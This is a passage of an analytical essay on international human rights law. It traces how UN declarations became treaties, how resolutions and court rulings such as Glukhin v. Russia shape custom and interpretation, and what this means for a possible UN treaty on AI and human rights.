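The Universal Declaration is a weaker precedent than it looks, because its drafters had always planned a treaty to go with it. They finished the declaration first because it was easier. The Assembly adopted it and, on the same day, asked the old Commission on Human Rights to keep working on a covenant. The Cold War then slowed the work. Western governments wanted to keep economic and social rights separate from civil and political ones, and in 1952 the Assembly agreed to two treaties. The Commission finished its drafts in 1954, and an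 Assembly committee spent the next 12 years reviewing them.

Decolonisation brought in the new UN members that got the Covenants finished. The UN had 58 members in 1948 and more than twice as many by 1966. The new members cared a great deal about self-determination, which became the first article of both treaties. They had also just helped to complete a treaty against racial discrimination, in 1965, so they knew the General Assembly could produce a human rights treaty. The Assembly adopted both Covenants in 1966 with no votes against.

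Campaigners played a larger part in the treaty on torture. Amnesty International began a worldwide campaign against torture in December 1972, and reports from Chile after the military coup of 1973 made the subject hard for governments to avoid. Sweden and the Netherlands led the effort at the UN. The General Assembly adopted a declaration in 1975 and asked for a draft convention in 1977, and Sweden submitted one within weeks.

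The negotiators then spent much of their time on enforcement. They argued about whether a state must prosecute or extradite a torturer found on its territory, even if the crime took place elsewhere, and about whether a committee could start an inquiry on its own. Argentina was one of the governments that resisted the rule on prosecution, but it dropped its objections after its return to democracy in December 1983. The Soviet Union and its allies accepted the inquiries once the negotiators let states opt out of them.

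An enforced disappearance occurs when state agents, or people acting with the state's support, seize someone and then refuse to say what has happened to them. In the early 1980s, relatives of people who had disappeared under Latin American military governments were asking for a treaty. They got a declaration in 1992 and a regional treaty for the Americas in 1994. In 2001 the Commission on Human Rights asked an expert to identify the gaps in existing law and, in the same resolution, agreed to set up a drafting group. The expert, Manfred Nowak, found large gaps. The group met from 2003 to 2005 under a French chair, and the new Human Rights Council approved its text in June 2006, in the Council's first resolution.

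The intervals in the table vary a good deal, but they look more alike when measured from the drafting mandate. The torture treaty entered into force about nine and a half years after its mandate of December 1977, and the disappearance treaty a little under ten years after its mandate of April 2001. Most of the difference between the two cases arose before the mandates, because governments waited two years after the declaration on torture to order a draft and more than eight after the declaration on disappearance.

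### Older people: fifteen years to reach the drafting table

On 3 April 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 58/13 without a vote (UN Human Rights Council, *Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group for the Elaboration of a Legally Binding Instrument*, 2025). The resolution created a group of states to draft a treaty on the rights of older persons.

The preparation had started in December 2010, when the General Assembly set up a working group on ageing to examine whether existing law protected older people well enough. Two years later the Assembly asked the group to consider proposals for a treaty. Only 54 states voted for that request, while five voted against and 118 abstained, a clear sign of indifference.

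The group kept meeting and did find gaps. *The Rights of Older Persons*, an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, explains that the international framework does not explicitly recognise age as a ground of discrimination. A few treaties mention age. The one on migrant workers forbids age discrimination, and the one on women covers social security in old age, but nothing in the framework addresses older people's rights as a whole. A 75-year-old woman refused a bank loan because of her age would have to argue that a general ban on discrimination covers her case.

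In 2024, after 14 sessions, the group acknowledged the gaps and recommended that states consider a treaty, among other options. The Assembly then closed the group and passed the matter to the Human Rights Council, according to HelpAge International's *UN Passes Landmark Resolution to Protect the Human Rights of Older People*. Argentina, Brazil, the Gambia, the Philippines and Slovenia wrote the resolution that the Council adopted the following spring. Human Rights Watch's *UN Treaty Older People's Rights Moves Ahead* (2025) credits the five governments with listening to older people and to the organisations that had campaigned for more than a decade.

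It is less clear why governments that had abstained in 2012 let the resolution through in 2025. By then they had more evidence. Governments, UN agencies, experts and others had submitted hundreds of documents, according to AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organisations. The world's population was also getting older. CNA's *As life expectancy rises, talks start on a UN treaty* (2026) reported that the UN expects the number of people over 65 to double in the next 50 years, to a fifth of everyone alive. The Covid-19 pandemic, which killed many people in care homes, probably influenced governments too. Regional treaties had also shown that the subject could be put into legal language. The Inter-American treaty has been in force since January 2017 and the African one since November 2024.

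Campaigners still saw a need for a treaty despite the UN's voluntary programme, the Decade of Healthy Ageing. CIVICUS Lens' *Rights in an ageing world* credits the programme with promoting better health care and more accessible long-term care, but argues that only a binding treaty can give people rights they can enforce.

Progress since the mandate has been slow. Human Rights Watch expected the drafting group to meet before the end of 2025, but it first met on 18 and 19 February 2026, to settle how it would work and who would lead it. The group elected Ambassador Carlos Mario Foradori of Argentina as chair and heard strong support for a convention, according to *IGWG1 Daily Bulletin DAY ONE* (2026) from GAROP, an alliance of organisations that campaign for the treaty. But GANHRI, which represents national human rights institutions, reports in *NHRIs contribute to first meeting of Intergovernmental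 Working Group* that the two days ended without agreement on procedure.

The UN's financial crisis may explain part of the delay. According to UN Geneva, the High Commissioner warned in June 2025 that his office could not carry out everything the Council had ordered. A drafting group is an obvious thing to postpone because it needs interpreters, translators and a meeting room for 193 delegations.

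The talks on substance began on 13 July 2026 and lasted five days. The chair opened them by reading out the mandate to "elaborate and submit to the Human Rights Council" a draft treaty, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Governments discussed the treaty's guiding principles, scope and institutions, and how states would implement it. Nearly 100 civil society organisations took part, according to the International Federation on Ageing, which sent a delegation. The group scheduled its next session for 26 to 30 October, to continue with the treaty's main provisions.

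Alejandro Bonilla García, who represents the federation at the UN in Geneva, said the question was no longer whether there should be a convention. He is a campaigner, but the mandate supports his view. Israel's delegate, for example, spoke at the July session of taking part constructively in the negotiation and recalled Israel's role in writing the disability convention, according to another United Nations transcript. Delegates could still disagree about a great deal, including who counts as old. EJIL: Talk! notes that there is no universally agreed legal definition of an older person.

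The group on disappearance took just under four years from its first session to the Assembly's adoption of the treaty. If the group on older people works as fast, the Assembly could adopt a convention in the middle of 2030, almost 20 years after the study began.

### Business and human rights: a mandate without the main players

On 26 June 2014 the Council voted to start drafting a treaty on transnational corporations and human rights. Resolution 26/9, which Ecuador and South Africa proposed, passed by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. So 20 of the Council's 47 members were enough to start negotiations meant to produce global law.

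The states voting against included the United States, Japan, South Korea and all nine EU members then on the Council, among them France, Germany and the United Kingdom. China, India and Russia voted in favour. Many of the companies the treaty would cover had their headquarters in states that opposed it.

The sponsors were concerned about people harmed by multinationals' operations. Franciscans International, a Catholic human rights organisation, explains that these people often cannot get compensation, especially when the company's activities cross borders. If a mine poisons a river in Zambia, for example, the local subsidiary may have no money, and courts in the parent company's home country may decide that the case should be heard elsewhere. A treaty could require those courts to hear it.

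The group on business had met 11 times by the end of 2025, and its chair had produced a first draft in 2018 and several revisions since. The 11th session, from 20 to 24 October 2025, drew 63 states, about a third of the UN's members. In *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), CIDSE, a network of Catholic development agencies that supports the treaty, saw significant progress and pointed to governments that had joined or come back. The return of absent governments is a good sign if it lasts, although people who have campaigned for something for a decade tend to see progress.

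In May 2026 the negotiators held the last of three consultations between sessions. Thirty-five states discussed the preamble and the definitions in article 1 and were still divided, according to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations*. The negotiations had been going on for 12 years, but negotiators often leave the preamble until late, and a definition can decide which companies a treaty covers. The twelfth session was due to run from 19 to 23 October 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Intergovernmental working group sessions*.

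The most important reason the work is so slow dates back to the vote. The United States stayed away from the early sessions. The EU attended, but as of late 2025 its member states had never given it a mandate to negotiate, so its delegates could comment on drafts but not agree to anything.

A non-binding standard can help prepare for a treaty, but it can also give governments that dislike the treaty a respectable reason not to negotiate one. Opponents of resolution 26/9 argued in 2014 that a treaty would distract from the non-binding UN Guiding Principles. The argument persisted at the 2025 session, where Britain's delegate thanked Ecuador for its leadership and then stressed Britain's commitment to the Guiding Principles, according to the UK government's *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*.

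The mandate also started a dispute over the treaty's scope that continues today. A footnote in resolution 26/9 limits the treaty to businesses with a transnational character and leaves out purely local ones. European governments replied that an injured factory worker needs the same protection whether the owner is foreign or local. They have a point, though it was also convenient for governments that did not want a treaty anyway.

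Companies have also lobbied, which is a central theme of *UN negotiations caught between corporate lobby and the struggle for global justice* (2025) by Celia Sudhoff of Global Policy Forum Europe. Negotiators also have very little time. The group meets for one week a year and had spent roughly 55 working days in formal session by the end of 2025. Its treaty would change rules on liability and jurisdiction in every country that joined. The group on older people expects to meet for two weeks a year.

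A divided vote does not always have this effect. The Assembly was also divided when it started the cybercrime negotiations, but it adopted a treaty five years later. Opponents of that treaty joined the negotiations and fought over the text because they worried about what the others would write without them, and because their own police forces could use the treaty. The business treaty offers governments no such benefit and would mostly create obligations for them and costs for their companies. In this respect, an AI treaty would be more like the business treaty than the cybercrime one.

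### Declarations that stayed declarations

Advocates of a new treaty like to cite the Universal Declaration and the ban on torture, and seldom mention the declarations that led nowhere. Of 19 fairly well-known human rights declarations that the Assembly adopted between 1948 and 2018, seven led to a UN treaty on the same subject and 12 did not:

- A treaty followed the declarations on human rights in general (1948), children (1959), racial discrimination (1963), women (1967), torture (1975), disabled people (1975) and enforced disappearance (1992).
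- No treaty has followed the declarations on territorial asylum (1967), religious intolerance (1981), non-citizens (1985), victims of crime (1985), development (1986), minorities (1992), violence against women (1993), human rights defenders (1998), indigenous peoples (2007), human rights education (2011), peace (2016) and peasants (2018).

The list is incomplete, and choosing different declarations would change the numbers somewhat. The recent declarations have also had less time to lead to treaties. The disability treaty came 31 years after its declaration and the children's treaty 30 years after, so a treaty on peasants in 2045 would not be unusually late. Still, none of the six listed declarations that the Assembly adopted after 1992 has led to a treaty.

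Some declarations that never led to treaties started out the same way as ones that did. On the same day in December 1962, the Assembly asked for a declaration and a convention on racial discrimination, and for the same two texts on religious intolerance. States finished both texts on race within three years. On religion, they disagreed about atheism and the right to change one's faith, and they didn't finish the declaration until 1981. They never finished the convention. In December 1992, the Assembly adopted declarations on enforced disappearance and on minorities at the same meeting, but only the one on disappearance led to a treaty.

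The declaration on indigenous peoples took more than 20 years to write. The Council approved it in June 2006, at the same session as the treaty on disappearance, and sent it to the Assembly. Namibia, on behalf of African governments worried about self-determination and their borders, won a vote there to postpone it. The Assembly adopted an amended version in September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all countries with large indigenous land claims, voted against it. They have since endorsed the declaration, which is much easier than ratifying a treaty because the declaration is not binding.

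The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, had already adopted a binding treaty on indigenous peoples in 1989, but only about two dozen states have ratified it. Any government that wanted to be bound could have joined. Indigenous organisations also might not gain from negotiating a new treaty, since states might use the talks to take back some of what they conceded in the 2007 declaration.

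Bolivia led the Council's work on the declaration on peasants, and the drafting group's mandate from 2012 was only to write a declaration. The Assembly adopted it in December 2018 by 121 votes to 8, with 54 abstentions. Most European governments abstained and a few voted against, so a treaty would have started without most of Europe. When the Council returned to the subject in 2023, it set up a group of experts to promote the declaration but did not order a treaty.

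A mandate to draft a treaty can also end in a non-binding text. In 2001 France and Germany asked the General Assembly for a treaty against cloning human beings, and it set up a committee to work on one. Hardly any government defended cloning babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, and Britain and others refused. In November 2003 an Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

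The cloning case should worry anyone who hopes for an AI treaty, because it also concerned a new technology and governments largely agreed about its worst use. They failed to agree on a treaty because some of them insisted that it also cover a disputed use. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would constantly face the same temptation. For instance, those that could agree to ban social scoring might still disagree about police use of face recognition.

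### Where resolution 63/15 stands

Resolution 63/15 has completed the first step, and the report that the High Commissioner's office is due to give the Council in about a year could begin the second. A list of good practices would not take the process much further, but supporters of a treaty could build on a report that, like Nowak's study of disappearance, examined which harms the existing treaties fail to cover.

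The resolution also gives treaty drafters less text to reuse than the declaration on torture did. The Assembly's 1975 declaration contained a definition of torture and a set of articles, and the drafters of the convention reused much of it. The AI resolution has no such definitions and few sentences that a drafter could turn into an obligation. An Assembly declaration like Shany's proposed bill of rights would fill that gap, but it would not be strictly necessary, since the Council gave the group on older people a mandate without one.

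An AI treaty needs a drafting mandate. The Council or the General Assembly would have to adopt a new resolution creating a group of states, open to all UN members, to "elaborate" a legally binding instrument on AI and human rights. Resolutions 26/9 and 58/13 both contain that verb. If either body creates a group only to study, discuss or exchange views, as the Assembly did for older people in 2010, drafting may be 15 years away.

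A mandate to negotiate a treaty needs only a majority of the Council members voting, so the eight states that wrote resolution 63/15 could in theory get one fairly soon. Their records on earlier mandates are mixed. In 2014, Austria voted against resolution 26/9, the mandate for a business treaty, while Algeria voted for it. The revised draft of the mandate for a treaty on older people's rights lists only Austria and Kuwait, of the eight, as sponsors, though others may have signed on later. Austria's change of position suggests that it judges each treaty separately and would be more likely to support a proposal backed by every region than one like resolution 26/9.

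The High Commissioner's report is due around October 2027, so a mandate based on it is unlikely before 2028. As a rough estimate from that date, an AI treaty would enter into force in late 2037 if it took nine and a half years, as the torture and disappearance treaties did. The disability treaty took less than six and a half years from the Assembly's decision to start work until entry into force, and at that speed an AI treaty could be in force in 2034. At the speed of the business negotiations, states would still be negotiating a draft in 2040.

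## How repeated resolutions become custom, and how courts and committees use them

Even on optimistic assumptions, a UN treaty on AI would not enter into force until the 2030s. But international law can change without a new treaty. States can create customary law through practices they accept as legally required, and courts and expert committees can apply an old treaty to a technology its drafters did not foresee. Resolutions help with both, though usually less than their sponsors hope.

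### The two tests for custom

The standard guide is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). The UN General Assembly elects the commission's 34 lawyers to study and codify international law. The commission began work on custom in 2012, led by the British lawyer Michael Wood, and the General Assembly welcomed the finished conclusions.

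Custom requires both a general practice and its acceptance as law, and the commission wants separate evidence for each.

A practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent, even if it is recent. Laws, court judgments, diplomatic letters and operations on the ground all count as practice, and a failure to act sometimes does too. The conduct must come from states or, in certain cases, international organisations. If every large AI company tested its systems for racial bias, that would not count as practice, although a lawyer could point to it when assessing how governments behave.

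Acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*, means that states follow a practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Canadian federal agencies, for example, assess the impact of automated decision systems because government policy requires it. Unless Canada also says that international law requires these assessments, they are weak evidence of a customary duty.

Under the commission's conclusion 12, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can be evidence that a rule exists, help one to develop, or restate one that already has both practice and acceptance behind it. In the longer version, *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, the commission rejects "instant custom" and says that a series of resolutions cannot create a customary rule by itself either.

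A resolution's value as evidence of custom depends on who adopted it, how they worded it and how many governments objected. The General Assembly's resolutions carry the most weight because nearly every state belongs to it. Those of smaller bodies, such as the 47-member Human Rights Council, usually carry less. It also matters whether the drafters referred to international law or avoided it, and what governments said when they explained their positions.

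### Nicaragua and nuclear weapons

The International Court of Justice relied heavily on resolutions in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua accused the United States of arming rebels against its government and mining its harbours. An American reservation kept the judges from applying the UN Charter to the dispute, so they had to decide whether custom also prohibited the use of force.

The judges inferred that states accepted that prohibition partly from how governments had treated Assembly resolutions, especially a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, which the Assembly had adopted without a vote. They reasoned that a government that consented to such a text might be accepting the rule itself and not just repeating the Charter. They added that one should draw this conclusion "with all due caution", and that practice must confirm it.

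Critics have since complained that the judges spent little time on practice, given how often states use force. The judges reasoned that a state which breaks a rule and then pleads an exception, such as self-defence, confirms the rule. By the same logic, a government that denied its police software was biased would weaken a rule against biased software less than one that claimed a right to use it.

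Ten years later the Court reached a different result on nuclear weapons. The Assembly had declared their use illegal in a series of resolutions starting in 1961, the first of which passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court found no customary rule specifically prohibiting the weapons, despite 35 years of resolutions. It found that the series showed deep concern but did not establish acceptance as law, because many states kept voting against the resolutions or abstaining. The nuclear powers and their allies also continued to rely on deterrence.

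The Court accepted that a series of resolutions may show states gradually coming to accept a rule. But opposition has to shrink over the course of the series, particularly among the states whose conduct the rule would change.

### When nobody asks for a vote

The Assembly adopted the 1970 declaration without a vote, and the Council did the same with resolution 63/15, but the two have little else in common. A special committee spent years negotiating the declaration, which dealt with what the Charter already required. Most resolutions, as the commission notes, receive less legal scrutiny than treaties, and governments often have political reasons for supporting them.

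The commission treats a government's dissociation from a consensus much like a vote against, as possible evidence that the government does not accept the text as law. China and India dissociated themselves from the Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies, which was still adopted by consensus. China mentioned "controversial" elements without giving details, according to Morocco World News. The consensus is therefore not proof that all 47 members accepted a legal duty, since it did not include China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's population.

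Governments can also contradict a text by what they do. Suppose a state accepts a resolution on meaningful human oversight, then buys a system that cancels benefits without anyone checking. Its diplomats' silence in Geneva would then be weak evidence that it accepts such oversight as a legal duty. Under the commission's conclusions, inconsistent conduct can reduce the weight of a state's practice, and a resolution is not evidence of custom where general practice is absent or contradicts it.

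### The right to a healthy environment

The Council's resolution on the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment is the best recent example of one that influenced the law. Neither Covenant contains this right, but when the Council took it up, it was already in regional treaties for Africa, the Americas and the Arab states, and more than 100 countries had some version of it in their constitutions or laws.

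On 8 October 2021 the Council recognised the right in resolution 48/13, led by Costa Rica, the Maldives, Morocco, Slovenia and Switzerland. The vote was 43 to none, with China, India, Japan and Russia abstaining. The Council invited the General Assembly to consider the matter, and on 28 July 2022 the Assembly recognised the right in resolution 76/300, by 161 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. China and Russia abstained again, but India and Japan voted in favour.

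The United States and the United Kingdom were among the 161 states that voted yes, but both explained that the resolution had no binding legal effect. Under the commission's approach, statements like these count against treating a vote as acceptance of a legal rule.

In March 2023 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The Court answered on 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts take them very seriously. On the right to a healthy environment, the International Court of Justice took four steps:

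1. It listed the evidence, including the regional treaties, the national laws and what states had told the Human Rights Council in the regular reviews of their records.
2. It called resolution 76/300 "evidence of the acceptance of this right" and gave the Assembly's vote. It cited Council resolution 48/13 only in a "see also" reference, without the vote.
3. It reasoned that people cannot fully enjoy the rights to life, health and an adequate standard of living without a healthy environment, so it is "difficult to see" how states could fulfil their human rights treaties without protecting this right too.
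4. It concluded that, under international law, the right is "essential for the enjoyment of other human rights".

The judges did not say that the right is customary law or that either Covenant contains it as a separate right. In this passage, they did not apply the two tests. The phrase "acceptance of this right" is looser than acceptance *as law*.

Lawyers quickly disagreed about what this meant legally. Verfassungsblog's *A Right Foundational to Humanity's Existence* (2025) reported that the judges had unanimously held the right to be a binding norm. *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, published by the American Society of International Law, was slightly more careful and described the Court as "effectively" recognising a binding right.

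It is easier to defend the more careful claim that a state party to the Covenants must now protect the environment to respect the rights it has already accepted, which is a binding legal duty. But the judges' unanimous vote was on the formal conclusions at the end of the opinion, which include a duty to protect the climate so that people can enjoy their human rights but do not mention a right to a healthy environment. Some judges also wrote separately that the Court should have called the right customary, which strongly suggests that it had not.

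The two resolutions therefore helped the Court, but its main argument, that other rights depend on a healthy environment, would have worked without them. They gave the right an agreed name, and the Assembly's vote showed that no government was willing to oppose it openly.

The Court's opinion came less than four years after the Council's resolution, but this is less encouraging for AI than it looks because the right to a healthy environment had a much longer history. African states wrote a version of that right into a treaty in 1981, and environmental campaigners came to the Council with decades of national law behind them.

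### Is there any custom on AI?

In resolution 63/15, the Council makes one clear statement about existing law, that international law applies to AI. The resolution is fairly good evidence that states accept this, especially since the Council and the Assembly have made similar statements before. But this is also the point that least needs evidence, since hardly any government disputes it.

The rest consists mostly of recommendations and aims. A government can agree that human oversight is worth promoting without acknowledging a legal duty to provide it. This was the Council's fifth resolution on digital technology, but the nuclear resolutions, which went further by declaring something illegal, show that repetition alone achieves little.

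The best candidate for a new customary rule is probably a duty to assess an AI system's effects on human rights before a public body uses it for something important. Environmental impact assessments are a good precedent. The United States began requiring them for federal projects in 1970, and other countries copied the idea. The International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that so many states had accepted the practice that general international law may now require an assessment where a project could seriously harm a neighbouring country. But the Court left each state to decide what its assessments must cover.

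AI assessments are at a much earlier stage. Canada requires them and the European Union has legislated for some, but the practice is far from widespread and representative. The states that require them have seldom said that international law requires it. If the idea spreads as environmental assessment did, a court might recognise a customary duty in the 2050s or 2060s. It could come sooner, since the commission sets no minimum period and governments are adopting AI fast, but they would have to adopt the safeguards fast too.

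Even then, some states could avoid being bound. A state is exempt from most customary rules if it objects clearly while the rule is forming, makes its objection known to other states and maintains it. China's remark about "controversial" elements would not be enough, because it did not specify which rule China was rejecting.

### How an old treaty reaches a new technology

Interpreting an existing treaty is quicker than forming new custom because the binding rule already exists. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The parties' later agreements and practice also count. If the parties chose a general word for a treaty meant to last, the word's meaning can evolve.

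For example, an 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to use the San Juan river for commerce. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that this covered carrying tourists, a business the negotiators were surely not thinking about. In its climate opinion, the court applied the 1982 convention on the law of the sea, which defines marine pollution as substances or energy that people introduce into the sea with harmful effects. The court found that greenhouse gases fit this definition, so a treaty older than the first UN climate convention now requires states to limit them.

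Article 17 of the Covenant on civil and political rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. This wording is also general, and it can certainly cover a police database, since it has already been applied to the effects of climate change. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee, the Covenant's treaty body of 18 experts, decided that Australia had violated article 17 by failing to protect the homes of Torres Strait islanders against those effects. The International Court of Justice cited the decision three years later.

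Treaty bodies also publish general comments, which explain what a right or article requires of every party. They usually publish a draft first, and governments and others can send in objections before the final version is adopted. In 1988 the Human Rights Committee said in a general comment on privacy that the law must regulate the collection of personal information on computers by both public and private bodies, although the Covenant does not mention computers.

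General comments do not bind states, but they carry more weight than ordinary expert advice because the parties to the treaty set up the committee to monitor it. In 2010, in a case about Congo's treatment of a Guinean businessman, the International Court of Justice said that it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations but did not have to follow them. The court sometimes disagrees with a committee. In 2021, in Qatar's case against the United Arab Emirates, it rejected the race discrimination committee's view that the ban on discrimination by "national origin" can cover a person's current nationality, and Qatar lost.

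### What the committees have written about AI

The treaty bodies have mostly dealt with AI inside general comments on other subjects:

| Committee | Subject and year | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | Right to life, 2018 | Keep autonomous weapons out of use unless they have established that the use respects the right to life |
| Human Rights Committee | Peaceful assembly, 2020 | Treat facial recognition in a crowd as a possible violation of privacy, even in a public place |
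| Economic and social rights | Science, 2020 | Spread the benefits of new technologies, reduce their risks, and require human rights due diligence, especially from large technology companies |
| Racial discrimination | Police profiling, 2020 | Assess facial recognition before using it, and let independent bodies monitor the public sector's AI tools |
| Children's rights | The digital environment, 2021 | Forbid by law the commercial profiling of children |

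These passages are short, but some are more definite than anything in resolution 63/15. The groups quoted by ISHR found that the resolution neglected surveillance and assembly. A demonstrator's lawyer can quote the Human Rights Committee on those subjects instead, which also has the advantage that the committee was interpreting a binding treaty.

The passages leave out a lot, including how a person can prove that an algorithm treated them unfairly and what a human reviewer must be able to do. The High Commissioner's report of June 2026 goes into more detail, but the High Commissioner's office is not a treaty body. If the Human Rights Committee adopted some of the report's recommendations in a new general comment on privacy, those recommendations would carry more legal weight.

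### Glukhin v. Russia

A court whose rulings bind the parties can go further. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. The police found pictures of this on Telegram, a messaging app. A week later they arrested Glukhin in the metro and, by his account, told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, a little under 300 euros, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration.

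On 4 July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to free expression and private life under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The judges called facial recognition particularly intrusive and required the highest level of justification for using it live. They also called for detailed rules on its use and strong safeguards against abuse. Russia had nothing close to an adequate justification, since Glukhin had been peaceful and his offence was minor. The judges awarded him 9,800 euros in damages, plus costs.

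He could have struggled to prove his case, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition or tell him about it. The judges accepted his account partly because the government offered no other explanation of how the police had found him so fast. This difficulty is common with AI. The UN's independent expert on racism, Ashwini K.P. (2024), warned in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* that automated decisions often leave less evidence than human ones, which makes discrimination harder to prove in court. Claimants will have a much better chance if other courts are as willing as the Strasbourg judges to draw conclusions from a government's failure to offer an explanation.

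The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The judges could still hear the case because the events took place while the 1950 convention bound Russia. Glukhin won, but Russia had already passed a law against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022.

The ruling is more useful in the other countries under the European court's authority, because their judges generally follow its interpretation, although their governments do not always do so. Hungary's parliament came uncomfortably close to Russia's practice in March 2025, when it let the police use facial recognition to identify people suspected of petty offences, including attending a banned Pride march.

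Courts have applied the same right to privacy to welfare software. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from many public agencies to pick out people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether it was fair or whether its intrusion on privacy was justified. They relied on the 1950 convention and did not need a law about algorithms. The government did not appeal.

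### What resolution 63/15 adds to interpretation

Resolution 63/15 is not an agreement among the parties to the Covenants about what the Covenants mean. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement on the interpretation of the whaling treaty. Most parties to the Covenants had no vote on resolution 63/15.

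Resolution 63/15 can still have a more modest use as evidence. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice cited Council resolutions from 2022 and 2023 to show that climate change affects rights such as health and an adequate standard of living. A court or committee could likewise cite resolution 63/15 to show that governments themselves regard AI as a danger to privacy and equality. A state would then find it awkward to call the danger speculative.

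The resolution could also help to clarify the vague phrase "due process". In 2007 the committee for the economic and social Covenant wrote in a general comment that a state may withdraw benefits only on reasonable grounds, under national law and with due process. If the woman who lost her disability benefit to faulty software complained to that committee, its members could decide that due process for automated decisions includes meaningful human oversight, and cite the Council's resolution as evidence that this safeguard is widely accepted.

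She could do this only if her country had accepted the committee's complaints procedure, which only about 30 states have done, and she would normally have to try the national courts first. A decision in her favour would not bind her government, but other governments could see from it what the committee expects of them.

A request for an advisory opinion on AI would be more ambitious. The General Assembly can make one by majority vote, and the Court took about 28 months to answer the Assembly's question on climate change. The judges could draw on the Covenants and the rulings on privacy, but they would have far less law to work with than they had on climate change, because AI has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement or of 50 years of environmental treaties. A cautious opinion that existing law applies and states must take due care would change little.

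### Did states agree to this?

Some governments object that committees and judges are making law that states never accepted. The objection is serious because international law rests largely on consent. No parliament that ratified the Covenant in the 1970s debated facial recognition. Committee members are independent experts, so voters cannot remove them, and they have some incentive to read their treaty broadly.

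The usual answer is that states knowingly consented to general words. They banned arbitrary interference with privacy without listing the methods they meant. A government that reads everyone's letters violates the treaty whether it uses machines or thousands of clerks. Limiting the treaty to the technology of 1966 would also let governments escape their obligations by buying new equipment.

States also keep considerable control. They elect the committee members, may comment on draft general comments and can reject the final version, since it does not bind them. In separate conclusions on treaty interpretation, also from 2018, the International Law Commission declined to presume that a party's silence means it accepts a committee's reading. Under the rules on custom, however, a state's silence may count as acceptance if it could have been expected to react to a new practice. States that joined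 the European convention did agree to let a court decide, and its judgments bind them in their own cases.

The objection is stronger against some interpretations than others. A rough test is whether the state would violate the treaty if officials did the same thing by hand. If an agency stopped a woman's benefit because a clerk had mixed up two files, and then refused to hear her, it would deny her due process, so applying the rule to software adds little. *Glukhin* is a harder case. Police officers have always looked for faces they know, but the judges set a stricter standard for cameras because they can do this constantly and across a whole city. Still, the judges had long required better reasons for deeper intrusions, so this was not a large step.

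A right to insist on a human decision fails the test, because an official working without automation could not violate it. If a committee announced such a right without a new text, it would be asking governments for something they had not promised, and many would probably ignore it.

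## How non-binding standards enter national and EU law

A parliament can write an international standard into a statute without waiting for a treaty, a court or a committee, and companies in that country then have to obey it. France, Germany and the EU have done this with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, while negotiators in Geneva were still arguing about the definitions in a treaty on the same subject. But a parliament can also amend or repeal the statute, and the EU has since weakened its version considerably.

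### How a legislature copies a standard

The simplest method is for a law to refer to the standard by name. A 2020 EU regulation defines which business activities count as environmentally sustainable. To use that label, a company must have procedures that keep it in line with the Guiding Principles, so the legislators did not have to write their own human rights rules.

More often, lawmakers rewrite the standard. Changing "should" to "must" is easy, but they also have to decide which companies to cover, which authority will check on them, what the penalty is and whether an injured person can sue. Soft-law texts usually leave these questions open, which is partly why governments readily accept them.

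A treaty is a slower way to regulate companies than a national law because it normally binds states. Governments have to negotiate and ratify it, and most must then pass a national law before companies have any obligations. A parliament that starts with the national law skips the first two steps, and its law can also cover foreign companies that do business in its territory.

### From the Guiding Principles to French and German law

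The Council endorsed the 31 Guiding Principles in June 2011 without a vote. Under them, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies of every size should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing the harm they might do, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works, and telling people about it.

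France made a version of this compulsory in March 2017. Campaigners there had pointed to the April 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom sewed clothes for Western brands. The French law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. These companies must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that covers their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Campaigners and unions can ask a court to order a company to comply, and victims can sue for damages.

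The French parliament also wanted fines of up to 10 million euros, but the Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect. It found the obligations too vague to justify a punishment, in part because they referred to human rights only in general terms. A law that copied from resolution 63/15 could face the same problem, since wording loose enough for 47 governments to accept may be too vague to support a penalty. French judges have since begun to supply some of the detail. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal group La Poste to improve its plan, partly because its risk map was too general.

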